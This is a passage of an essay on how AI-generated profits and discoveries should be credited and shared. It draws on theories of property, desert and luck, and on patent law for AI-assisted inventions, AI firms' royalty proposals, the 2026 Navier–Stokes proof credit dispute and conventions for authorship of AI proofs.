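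Economists avoid this by considering small changes, such as one more engineer or chip. If doubling every input exactly doubles output, paying each input its marginal product uses up all the income. AI development does not fit this pattern well, because training a model is very expensive while serving one more user is cheap. A company that charged only the cost of serving that user could never pay for the training. It has to charge more, and the marginal-product argument does not determine how much more it deserves.

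The argument also doesn't show that owners deserve what their property adds to output. A chip may add $50,000, but a shareholder in the company that owns it may have inherited the shares. Shareholders who saved and took risks have a better case, although it is partly about how much return investors need before they will invest.

### Is income before tax really yours?

All of these arguments start from income before tax and treat tax as taking something people already own. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel rejected this in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). A modern market needs a government to enforce contracts and to define and protect property, and a government needs taxes. Nobody could have earned their present pre-tax income without taxes, because the market that paid it would not exist.

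Murphy and Nagel concluded that property rights are legal conventions, and that tax law is part of what defines them. On their view, we should ask whether the whole system of property and tax is just, because it makes no sense to judge a tax by how much it takes from what people owned beforehand. If an AI company makes $100 billion before tax and the law takes $30 billion, the company has to show that a system with a lower tax would be fairer or work better, rather than simply object that the $30 billion was its own.

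This does not mean that the state owns everything or that taxes should be high. A just system might leave companies with most of their profits, perhaps to encourage investment or to protect people's freedom to run their own businesses.

Libertarians reply that the law protects property rights but does not create them. People need the police to protect them from assault, but their right not to be assaulted does not come from the police. Likewise, a farmer who clears unused land has a claim to the crop even if no court exists to enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes individual rights as Nozick's main standard for judging what a state does. If such rights exist before the law, the state may perhaps charge for protecting them, but it cannot treat everything it protects as open to redistribution.

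The reply is fairly convincing for a person's body and for simple possessions. It is weaker for an AI company, whose profits depend on trade secrets, enforceable contracts and limited liability, which protects shareholders from the company's debts. Without a legal system, it is unclear what rights anyone would have to these. In a dissertation on patents, Binns argues that inventions do not always meet even Locke's conditions for ownership. A libertarian could answer that companies are only groups of people using their natural right to make agreements. But limited liability also binds people who never agreed to it, such as a bystander whom the company injures.

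### How much each argument would protect

Suppose the company in the six-month example makes a profit of $50 billion a year for 20 years. That is $1 trillion in all, or 5% of what the technology is worth to the world.

If Locke's argument works as he intended, the company may keep the whole $1 trillion, as long as it leaves enough and as good for others. If labour creates a right only to the value it adds, the company may keep only the part that came from its own work, but nobody knows how to measure that part.

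Under Nozick's argument, the company would also be entitled to the whole $1 trillion if it acquired everything justly and its rivals were free to compete. If the company used a patent to keep out the rival, it would be entitled to all of its profit for only the first six months, about $25 billion. After that, it could keep what it would have earned in competition, but not the extra profit from shutting the rival out.

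If people deserve what they add, the company deserves at most $500 billion, or half of its profit, because that is the value of the technology's earlier arrival. In Clark's competitive market, the company would receive only the ordinary return on its labour and capital, and no rent.

If Murphy and Nagel are right, the company is entitled to whatever part of the $1 trillion a just system of property and taxation would leave it. Earning the money before tax would not by itself entitle the company to any of it.

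## Does luck weaken a discoverer's claim?

In 1928 the researcher Alexander Fleming returned to his laboratory from a holiday and found that mould had got into one of his dishes of bacteria and stopped them growing. The mould made penicillin, the first antibiotic. According to Goold and Simon, Fleming chose not to apply for a patent because nature had invented the drug and he had "only discovered it by accident". If his reasoning was right, a company that finds something valuable by accident may have a weaker claim to the proceeds than one that set out to make it.

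The accident may have been even less likely than the usual story suggests. Blake explains in *The Penicillin Myth* that penicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing, so scientists who later added it to mature colonies could not reproduce what Fleming described. In a 1970 book, the bacteriologist Ronald Hare reported that the effect did appear if the mould and the bacteria started together in a cool room, because the cold slowed the bacteria more than the mould. Hare concluded that Fleming had needed three pieces of luck: the mould landed on the dish at the right time, Fleming failed to put the dish in an incubator, and a heatwave gave way to cool weather just as he went on holiday. Nobody can confirm this, because Fleming's notebook first mentions the mould almost two months after his return.

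Fleming did more than get lucky, though. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, he had been looking for substances that kill bacteria since serving as a medical officer in the First World War. He later said his only merit was that he did not neglect the observation. *Reappraising Fleming's snot and mould* reports that he and his associates worked on penicillin for half a year after the observation.

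A decade later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford began to turn penicillin into a usable drug. Florey did not patent the work either, although Chain begged him to. *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* reports that Britain then had to buy the technology back from the United States. In 1948 Andrew Moyer, who had helped work out how to mass-produce the drug, received a patent on a production method, according to Europeana's *How Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin*. So a discoverer who gives up a claim does not necessarily leave the gains to everyone, because people who develop the discovery further can make their own claims.

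### Credit for what people control

Fleming's modesty fits what philosophers call the Control Principle, the idea that people deserve praise or blame only for what they control. Many people find this plausible. For example, you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes once you learn that somebody pushed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that, under this principle, two people should not get different amounts of credit if they differ only in ways they could not control.

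Imagine two AI companies, Alder and Birch. Each spends $10 billion on an equally sound plan to train a model for office work, and each makes the profit it expected. But Alder's model can also design much better batteries, which brings in another $90 billion. Neither company planned for this. Each had a one in ten chance of a surprise this valuable, and their results differed only because the computers processed the training data in a random order.

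If credit depends on control, Alder deserves no more than Birch, but how much each deserves is still an open question. Perhaps neither deserves anything beyond the planned profit, or perhaps they should split the $90 billion. Another possibility is to reward both for the quality of their decisions. A one in ten chance of $90 billion is worth $9 billion on average, so each company would get $9 billion, leaving $72 billion that neither had earned. That money might not be free for other uses, because a fund that paid $9 billion for every such plan would need it to cover the times when nobody found anything.

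In *Moral Luck*, Nagel accepted that the Control Principle is compelling but showed how often people depart from it. People blame a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian far more than an equally drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement. Philosophers now call luck in how things turn out "resultant luck".

Goold and Simon find the same kind of luck in many discoveries. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber after a batch accidentally ended up on a stove. Wilson Greatbatch developed the pacemaker after taking the wrong resistor out of a box. In 1963 Abraham Zapruder set out to film President Kennedy's motorcade and recorded his assassination. Someone equally diligent could have come away with nothing of value. Louis Pasteur and others, for example, had studied the medical uses of moulds from the late nineteenth century without making Fleming's discovery.

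Nagel also identified circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations people face. Bill Gates went to a private school that happened to have a computer terminal, and later said that without the school there would have been no Microsoft. In August 1945, two photographers took pictures of the same kiss in Times Square. Alfred Eisenstaedt got the copyright in his picture, but Victor Jorgensen got none in his because American law gave navy photographers no copyright in pictures they took on duty.

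Constitutive luck is luck in who people are, including their abilities and temperament. Derek Amato, who had played the guitar, could suddenly compose complex piano music after a brain injury at 39. Other talented people did not choose their genes or their parents either. Nagel's remaining category is luck in the earlier causes that determine what people do, which is the problem of free will.

Some philosophers try to keep the Control Principle by separating what people are responsible for from how much credit they deserve. On this view, Alder is responsible for the batteries and Birch is not, but both deserve the same credit. That would explain why people remember Goodyear rather than an equally careful chemist who found nothing, without implying that Goodyear deserved more money.

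### If nobody deserves their talents

Nagel's categories make it hard to use luck as an argument against windfalls but not against ordinary pay. Birch's engineers made no surprise discovery, but they were still lucky to be good at mathematics and to start their careers when AI companies were hiring. If people deserve only what comes from things they fully control, they may not even deserve their salaries. Nagel thought the principle does lead to conclusions like this and that the problem has no solution. He did not think we could drop the principle, because a lack of control still seems to matter in each new case.

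John Rawls made a related point about whole economies in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In a free market, people's incomes depend heavily on their natural talents, their upbringing and chance. Rawls called these factors arbitrary from a moral point of view and thought it unjust to let them determine how much people have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong and a weak argument for more equality based on luck. The strong argument is that undeserved advantages are wrong, so justice requires removing them. The weak argument presumes that people should have equal amounts. It uses luck only to answer the objection that redistribution takes what people have earned, since that objection fails if they did not earn it.

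The weak argument is easier to defend, but it will not persuade someone who presumes that people may keep what they make or receive in trade. Nozick also replied that people can deserve what they achieve with their talents even if they did nothing to deserve the talents.

Rawls, like Murphy and Nagel, would let Alder keep whatever part of the $90 billion a just legal system allowed. The surprise discovery of the batteries would matter little to him, because the talents behind the planned office software were just as much a matter of luck. His argument therefore applies to all large incomes and gives no reason to tax windfalls more heavily than the rest.

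### Can people own what they made by luck?

Lemley raised luck in 2015 as an objection to basing intellectual property on labour. The law gives valuable patents to people who make accidental discoveries and valuable copyrights to photographers who were in the right place at the right time. Goold and Simon develop this remark into two arguments and reject both.

The Entitlement Argument is that lucky creators own nothing, because people own what they create only if they labour enough to create it, and lucky creators do not. The Legitimacy Argument is that if the law routinely grants property that no labour justifies, the legal system is illegitimate unless it has some other justification, such as encouraging people to invent things.

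Goold and Simon reply that most lucky creations also involve labour. Zapruder changed his plans because of rain, decided against filming from his office window and climbed onto a concrete block despite his vertigo. In 2011 the photographer David Slater wanted close-ups of macaques in Indonesia, but the monkeys were nervous around people. By his account, he left a camera with a remote trigger near them and stood back, and they photographed themselves. One grinning self-portrait became famous. An American court held that an animal cannot own copyright, and lawyers still disagree about whether Slater can own the copyright in the picture. Goold and Simon point out that he had trekked into the wilderness, chosen the camera settings and spent days watching the monkeys.

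On Locke's theory, picking up acorns is enough labour to own them, so lucky creators can own what they make even if they do very little. Darnella Frazier was 17 when she recorded the murder of George Floyd on her phone in 2020. The recording took little effort, but the labour was hers. If people owned only what was entirely under their control, as a critic could insist, nobody would own anything.

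Goold and Simon accept that a few creations come from luck alone. In the film *Forrest Gump*, the hero wipes his muddy face on a yellow shirt and leaves a smiley face on it. They think nobody would naturally own that image, and they say the same about the mould in Fleming's dish, but not about the hard work of isolating penicillin from it. Patent law makes roughly the same distinction. Nobody can patent a natural mould, because it is a discovery, but a way of isolating a drug from it may count as an invention. Fleming was right that he had not invented the mould, but this would not have prevented a patent on the later work.

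They defend the legitimacy of the whole system by arguing that existing rules already exclude most purely lucky claims, and that a system can be reasonable even though judges will sometimes give property to the wrong person. This seems right, although they support their belief that pure luck is rare with examples rather than a count. That belief also depends on how much earlier work counts as labour. They include years spent practising a craft, but not everything that happened to a person beforehand. Under a narrower definition, more discoveries would look like pure luck.

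On their account, Alder would own its model, including the model's ability to design batteries, because Alder built it on purpose. They expect machine learning to produce more creations that surprise their makers, and they want the law to accept luck as a normal part of creating things. Birch did just as much work and also owns its model, but that model is worth much less.

### Ownership and market value

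Even if Alder owns the model, it may not deserve the whole $90 billion. Goold and Simon argue that deserving an intellectual property right is different from deserving everything the market will pay for it. The market value also depends on how much buyers want the product, how rich they are, and how long and how widely the law keeps competitors out.

Suppose a lucky photograph earns $50,000 a year. A ten-year copyright would bring the photographer $500,000, and a seventy-year copyright would bring $3.5 million. The photographer did the same work in both cases, so we cannot use the work to decide which sum is right. Goold and Simon think lucky creators often deserve a right of some kind, but that the rights they now receive may be too strong.

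Even Nozick would not let Alder use a patent to shut out rivals who designed the same batteries independently. An owner might reply that owners may sell at any price buyers accept, but that would not justify excluding those rivals. Legislators could shorten such a patent without denying that Alder owns its model or that it did valuable work.

### Finders keepers

Kirzner thought that dividing a discovery into labour and luck leaves out the most important part, which is that somebody noticed an opportunity. He set out an early version of this view in *Producer, Entrepreneur, and the Right to Property*, a 1973 paper republished by Mises Daily. He argued that workers, machines and materials do not come together by themselves. The entrepreneur sees what they could make and decides to make it, and in that sense creates the whole product. On this view, suppliers receive the market price for what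 they provide, and the entrepreneur may keep the rest as pure profit.

Candela, in *The Entrepreneurial Justice of the Market Process*, gives the example of Malcom McLean, who made container shipping a business. Ships, cranes, trucks and containers had existed for decades. McLean, a truck driver, saw that a crane could move a whole container from a ship to a truck, so nobody would have to unload the goods by hand at the port. In such cases, Kirzner's finders-keepers rule gives an unowned thing to whoever discovers its value and takes possession of it.

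Kirzner did not deny that some people are lucky enough to be surrounded by opportunities, but he held that they still have to be alert enough to see them. For example, Hare, who worked in Fleming's department, recalled in a passage that Blake quotes that he and his colleagues glanced at the mouldy dish that led to penicillin and promptly forgot about it. By Kirzner's standard, Fleming had no reason to give up a claim just because the mould arrived by accident.

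FEE's *Book Review* (1990), by the economist Charles Baird, explains how Kirzner deals with Locke's requirement to leave enough for others. Before the discovery, the opportunity was not available to anyone, so the finder takes nothing from others. This argument is convincing if nobody else would have noticed the opportunity, but much less so in a close race. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that a speculator can make a fortune by acting seconds before everyone else, which benefits society very little. In the 1973 paper, Kirzner replied that finders-keepers does not depend on how much sooner the finder acted, but he conceded that people could reject the rule for this reason. The concession matters a great deal if Birch would have found the same ability a month later.

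Baird also explains that Kirzner distinguished discovery from search. People search for something when they know they lack it, as when a company tests thousands of chemicals for a particular effect. They discover something when they find it without having had any idea there was anything to find.

So it matters how Alder learned about the batteries. If both models had the ability but only Alder's staff noticed, Alder would get the whole $90 billion under Kirzner's rule. If only Alder's model had it, and a routine test that both companies run picked it up, then Alder was searching and its alertness contributed little. Kirzner also thought that employers can hire labour but not alertness, so if an engineer noticed the ability while trying something else, the engineer might have a stronger claim than the shareholders.

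Finders-keepers also doesn't clearly justify a patent. Kirzner listed patent laws among the grants of monopoly power that hinder the market, according to an article on Mises Wire. Alder could keep what it earned by being first, but it would need another argument for stopping Birch from making the same batteries.

### Gambles people choose

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a different distinction, between option luck and brute luck, in *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981). Option luck is luck in the outcome of a gamble that a person chose and could have declined. Brute luck is all other luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts someone who loses a fortune in high-stakes gambling with someone who loses as much in an earthquake. Many people who want to compensate others for bad luck would help the earthquake victim but not necessarily the gambler.

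Dworkin applied the same reasoning to winners. If two people accept the same gamble on the same terms, the winner does not owe the loser compensation. Both wanted the chance of a large gain, and neither could have had it if the winner always had to share. So if the training runs were gambles of this kind, Alder does not owe Birch any of the $90 billion, since Birch had the same chance and would have kept the money if it had won.

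It is less clear that either company chose this gamble. They were trying to make office software, and someone who strikes oil while digging a cellar has not gambled on oil. However, AI developers know that models sometimes turn out to have abilities nobody planned for. If investors paid for the chance of an unexpected benefit, the batteries look more like option luck, even though nobody could have said what the benefit would be.

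Most people never had the chance to join the gamble on equal terms. A nurse could not spend $10 billion training a model. She could perhaps buy a few shares in both companies, which would protect her from picking the wrong one, but her stake would be tiny. From her point of view, it is largely brute luck that others had the money and talent to found Alder.

Dworkin recognised that differences in talent are also brute luck. He proposed basing taxes on the insurance people would have bought if they had not known how much their talents would earn. Alder therefore has a good answer to Birch's complaint, but needs a different one for people who could not afford to gamble.

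### A duty to give a windfall away

These views all concern what lucky people may keep. In *Pandemic Windfalls and Obligations of Justice*, written in response to Covid-19, Berkey asks whether they must give some of it away even if no law requires it. The world's billionaires gained almost $4 trillion between March and December 2020, while millions of people fell into poverty. Berkey also had less wealthy people in mind, such as office workers who kept their jobs and saved money by working from home.

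Berkey begins with theories that judge a distribution by its outcome. On these theories, there is always some reason to move money from a person who has more than justice allows to one who has less, because doing so makes the outcome less unjust. A rich person might answer that, in an unjust society, they planned carefully to avoid ending up poor, and that they should be allowed to keep the results so long as they support fairer laws. Berkey thinks this excuse might sometimes work. But it does not work for a windfall, because the gain did not come from careful planning.

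Berkey needs a different argument for people who think that justice depends on fair procedures and is mainly the government's responsibility. On their view, a private gift may not make the distribution any more just. He replies that governments cannot prepare for every unpredictable event, so the people harmed by one have to wait for help that may never come. He adds that those who gained from the event can help sooner.

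The duty covers only windfalls in Berkey's narrow sense, so nobody has to give up money they ought to have had anyway. Berkey admits it is hard to say how much of a person's gain is a windfall. The battery money could count as a windfall for Alder's owners, since he leans towards including unplanned gains from planned projects.

What each owner owes would then depend on what they already have. Suppose a founder owns 10% of Alder and receives $9 billion, while a nurse's pension fund passes on $900 to her. If the founder was already richer than justice allows, the whole $9 billion is a windfall and should go to people who have too little. The nurse may keep her $900 if she has less than she ought to have. Someone as rich as the founder might owe the money even if the batteries had not been a surprise. Berkey doubts that careful planning can excuse keeping a vast fortune while others are extremely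 badly off, at least on outcome-based theories.

The argument about unpredictable events is weaker for AI than for a pandemic. Nobody could have predicted the batteries, but governments have had years of warning that AI companies might make enormous profits, and they can pass general tax laws without knowing which company will get lucky. If they do, and the laws are just, someone who thinks fair procedures are what matter could say the founder's duty is to pay the tax. If they don't, people in need would be waiting for help, as they were in the pandemic, and the founder could help them before a new law is passed.

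## Who has a claim to a discovery made with AI?

So far, Alder itself has discovered what its model can do. But AI companies sell access to their models, so customers will often make the discoveries, and then more people have a claim to them.

Suppose a small drug firm, Rowan, pays Alder $5,000 to use its model for a month. Rowan's chemist describes a protein involved in a kidney disease and asks for molecules that might block it. The model lists 200. The chemist picks 20, a contract laboratory makes and tests them for $400,000, and one works in mice. A large drug company then pays for trials in patients, and the drug eventually brings in $10 billion in sales.

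### Who did what

Rowan chose the disease, asked the question and risked money on the tests. If nobody else was working on that protein, patients might have waited many years for the drug without Rowan. If fifty other firms asked much the same question that month, Rowan's contribution was small. Rowan may still own the result, since on Goold and Simon's reading of Locke even a little labour is enough.

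Alder's model may have done the hardest step, but Alder had no particular disease in mind when it built the model. How much Alder added depends on whether a rival's model would have led to the same molecule. Alder also sold the use of its model at a price it chose, so on Nozick's theory it has no further claim.

The laboratory found out which molecule worked, but it was paid for the work, and another laboratory could have done it. The company that ran the trials took by far the largest financial risk. The public has a claim too, because taxpayers may have funded the research that identified the protein, and patients volunteered for the trials. The people whose writing trained the model can similarly argue that they should be paid for their data.

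The drug might not exist if any one of these groups had been missing. As with the engineers and the data centre, their contributions add up to far more than 100%.

### Why an AI cannot be an inventor

Most of this doesn't matter under patent law, which gives the first right to a patent only to the drug's inventor. The inventor usually transfers that right to an employer.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler wanted to test whether a machine could be an inventor. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an American appeals court ruled against him. The law defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and the judges found no sign that Congress meant anything else. They did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with an AI's help.

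The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler, in December 2023. He had argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court said this rule covers physical things, not inventions. By the same reasoning, Alder does not own Rowan's drug just because it owns the model. But the court added that Thaler might have done better if he had called himself the inventor and DABUS a sophisticated tool.

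The EU has no single law on who counts as an inventor. Many applicants go through the European Patent Office, which also covers countries outside the EU. The office's appeal board decided in 2021 that an inventor must have legal capacity, which machines lack. The board knew of nothing to stop a machine's user or owner from naming themselves as the inventor. The office does not check whether the person named is the real inventor. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a human name on the application but let Thaler describe himself as the person who had prompted DABUS to produce the invention.

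In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on whether a person had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and told examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Examiners now apply the ordinary test of conception, which requires an inventor to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind.

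Rowan may struggle to meet this test. American courts have held that conceiving a new chemical means knowing its structure and a way to make it, and Rowan's chemist had only a goal until the model suggested the structure. She could argue that she conceived the drug when she chose the molecule and worked out how to make it. A competitor would reply that she only recognised that the model's suggestion was good. Her claim would be stronger if she had redesigned the molecule herself.

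The people who ran the tests have an even weaker claim. In the 1980s the drug company Burroughs Wellcome thought the compound AZT might treat HIV and sent it to scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, who showed that it worked against the virus in human cells. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the appeals court held that the government scientists were not joint inventors on five of the six patents in dispute, because the company's staff already had the complete idea and the tests only confirmed it.

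If the model had the idea and the laboratory only confirmed it, Rowan's drug may have no inventor in law, and then nobody can hold a valid patent on the molecule. A drug company may not pay for trials if its rivals can copy the drug as soon as it works. But even without a patent, a company that wins US approval for a new chemical drug generally gets five years of protection from generic versions that rely on its data, no matter who or what invented the drug.

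The rules also encourage applicants to play down what the AI did, because those who say less about it have a better chance of getting a patent. Thaler lost because he insisted that no human had made the inventions.

### What the contract settles

The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic give the customer whatever rights the company has in the model's output. If Alder's terms are similar, it cannot later demand part of the money from the drug. But Alder can only give the customer rights it has, and it has no patent on the molecule. The terms also do not stop another customer from getting the same suggestion.

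| | Could they be the inventor? | How they gain by default |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan's chemist | Perhaps | Salary, and any shares in Rowan |
| The AI model | No | It does not |
| Alder | Not merely for building the model | The $5,000 fee |
| The laboratory | Usually not | The $400,000 fee |
| The company that runs the trials | Not merely for running them | Profit from sales, after paying Rowan |
| The public | No | The drug itself, and tax on the profits |

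Most of the money therefore goes to Rowan and the company that runs the trials. Alder receives $5,000 for its part in a drug with $10 billion in sales, so an AI company might understandably want different terms.

### Taking a share of customers' discoveries

OpenAI began to discuss such terms publicly in January 2026. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." At Davos, according to The Information, she suggested that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug that a customer discovered with its technology. On OpenAI's podcast, she said that if a customer's drug took off, "we get a licensed portion of all its sales" (quoted in *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*).

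Some people took this as a claim on everyone's discoveries. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that the company did not plan to take a share from individual users or scientists. Friar had meant partnerships that large organisations had shown interest in.

In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a different bargain, in which OpenAI could pay for a drug company's use of its models and then "get some royalty", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He said OpenAI had no such deals at the time. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes the idea as sharing risk with customers as well as selling them computing.

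Whether a royalty is fair depends heavily on who takes the risk. Suppose Alder gives 100 small firms $1 million of computing each, and only one develops a drug, which brings in $10 billion in sales. Alder has spent $100 million, so a 1% royalty on that drug would return its money. If the sales come 12 years later and Alder's investors want 8% a year, it needs about 2.5%. The successful firm then pays about $250 million for $1 million of computing. That looks like almost pure rent once the drug has succeeded, but when Alder provided the computing, it could expect only an ordinary return. The royalty is much harder to defend if Alder also charges full price for the computing, because then its customers take all the risk.

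In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) predicted that the plan would fail. One obstacle is competition, because Rowan has no reason to give up 2.5% of its sales if another company's model suggests equally good molecules for a flat fee. Alder could insist on a royalty only if its model were clearly better or Rowan could not afford to pay in advance.

In a comment reproduced under *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*, a reader also objects on principle, comparing the idea to a publisher claiming part of your income because you learned your profession from its books. The comparison works well for an ordinary subscription but less well for Altman's version, since a publisher that gave students free books in return for a share of their later earnings would at least have taken a risk on them.

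Biologists have dealt with similar demands before. In *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998), the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg discussed "reach-through" licences, in which the owner of a research tool claims rights in whatever its users later discover. They saw that a laboratory with little money could use the tool now and pay only if the research succeeded, but they worried about what would happen when the owners of many tools all wanted a share. If Rowan owed each of ten suppliers 2.5% of its sales, it would owe a quarter of its sales before paying for anything else.

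Even so, Friar's licensing idea still comes up. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with the drug company Novo Nordisk, after earlier agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* mentions the idea alongside the deal, but neither company responded to the publication's request for comment.

To collect a royalty, Alder would also need to know which discoveries came from its model. Rowan could alter a molecule slightly and say that its own chemist thought of it. Alder could check by reading Rowan's prompts, but those contain Rowan's most valuable secrets. A dispute in September 2026 showed how badly trust can break down between an AI company and researchers who use its products.

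### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, this came 12 hours after an announcement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but did this research privately. They had relied heavily on AI models to prove a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours, but disagree about what this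 means.

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had quietly chosen to work with a smooth outside force, an approach that came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he said he knew of almost nobody else using it, so he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof also involved a force. He says OpenAI first told him that its model had simply been given the problem statement, and that he learned only later in the discussions that a whole team had worked on it.

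The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He also says OpenAI suggested he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, and that he refused. He says he is not accusing anyone and does not know whether OpenAI used their data.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September it heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it decided to try its newest model on all those still open. It assigned different groups of AI agents to every version of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force. About 100 agents first settled the Euler question without a force, a different version from the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group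 of about 10,000 found the proof 88 hours after the start. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. At a press briefing covered by Scientific American, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. But OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

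Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the rumour was useful because it suggested a famous problem was within reach. If the pair's data did improve the model slightly, the pair contributed to the proof in a way nobody can measure. Rowan faces the same risk if Alder trains on its customers' sessions, because Rowan's questions about the kidney protein could help the next model suggest the same molecule to a competitor.

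The dispute can also hide how much both sides owe to other people. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's solution uses a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Buckmaster also credits the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

### Whose name goes on the paper

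AI companies and mathematicians disagree on how to sign a proof like this. Three months before the dispute, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) said that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and about 4,400 people had signed it by late November.

The main argument for this convention is that somebody has to be responsible for the work, for example if a proof turns out to be wrong. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI systems cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions.

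OpenAI's paper on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős lists only "OpenAI" as the author. The blog Computational Complexity discusses this choice in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The blog had named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, but Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result. OpenAI added in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it came about.

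Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that this conflicts with the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, which require every author to be an identifiable human. OpenAI does take responsibility for the correctness of its proofs. The blog quotes one Leiden Declaration author, who called it clever and extremely political to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

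Anthropic credits the model itself. The company announced that an unreleased research version of Claude wrote the paper on prime numbers described in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

Each convention leaves something out. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, gives the example of another Erdős problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it after Liam Price prompted it, and several experts then verified the solution. If only humans can be authors, a reader may think that Price or the experts found the proof. Crediting only the company would hide all of them, and crediting only the model would leave nobody to answer for mistakes. A reader of Silicon Reckoner suggests listing the AI as a co-author while a human takes responsibility for the whole paper. That seems more accurate than the alternatives, at least when a human has checked the work.

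Mathematicians increasingly need a rule like this. A quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

### Where credit and money come apart

OpenAI can easily credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa without taking anything away from the people who finished the proof. But every dollar Rowan pays Alder leaves less for Rowan's own staff and investors. Mathematicians can therefore be generous in deciding who deserves credit, while the same generosity with money could leave too little for drug trials.

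The Navier–Stokes proof earned hardly any money directly. Nobody can patent a theorem, and OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. The company can still gain commercially if the proof persuades customers and investors that its models are the best. The Leiden Declaration objects to companies using mathematics as advertising in this way. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa may get plenty of credit for their ideas, but they have no claim on any revenue the publicity brings.

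Rowan could lose money by being honest about how its drug was discovered. If it says that the molecule came from the model and not from a human, it follows OpenAI's principle about proofs but may lose its patent. If it names the chemist as the inventor, it may keep the patent but credit her with something she did not think of. Legislators could remove this conflict by letting applicants disclose that an invention was made by AI and giving the patent to whoever arranged the work. They would then have to decide whether Rowan or Alder arranged it, and whether someone who did so little should get the usual 20 years.

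Another reader of Silicon Reckoner argues that an AI company that wants credit for the good effects of its outputs should accept liability for the bad ones. The same argument could apply to royalties. If Alder wants 2.5% of the sales of Rowan's drug, Rowan could reasonably ask it to pay 2.5% of any damages for harm to patients.

Some mathematicians want their field to care less about who owns a result. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to end an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records, and want mathematicians to focus on understanding and explaining mathematics. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether humans or AI systems make the discoveries. This is easier to accept for a theorem, which anyone can use for free once it is published.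 A patient with kidney disease cannot use Rowan's drug until somebody has paid for the trials, and may then be unable to afford it until cheaper copies arrive.

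## Are the people whose work AI was built on owed a share?

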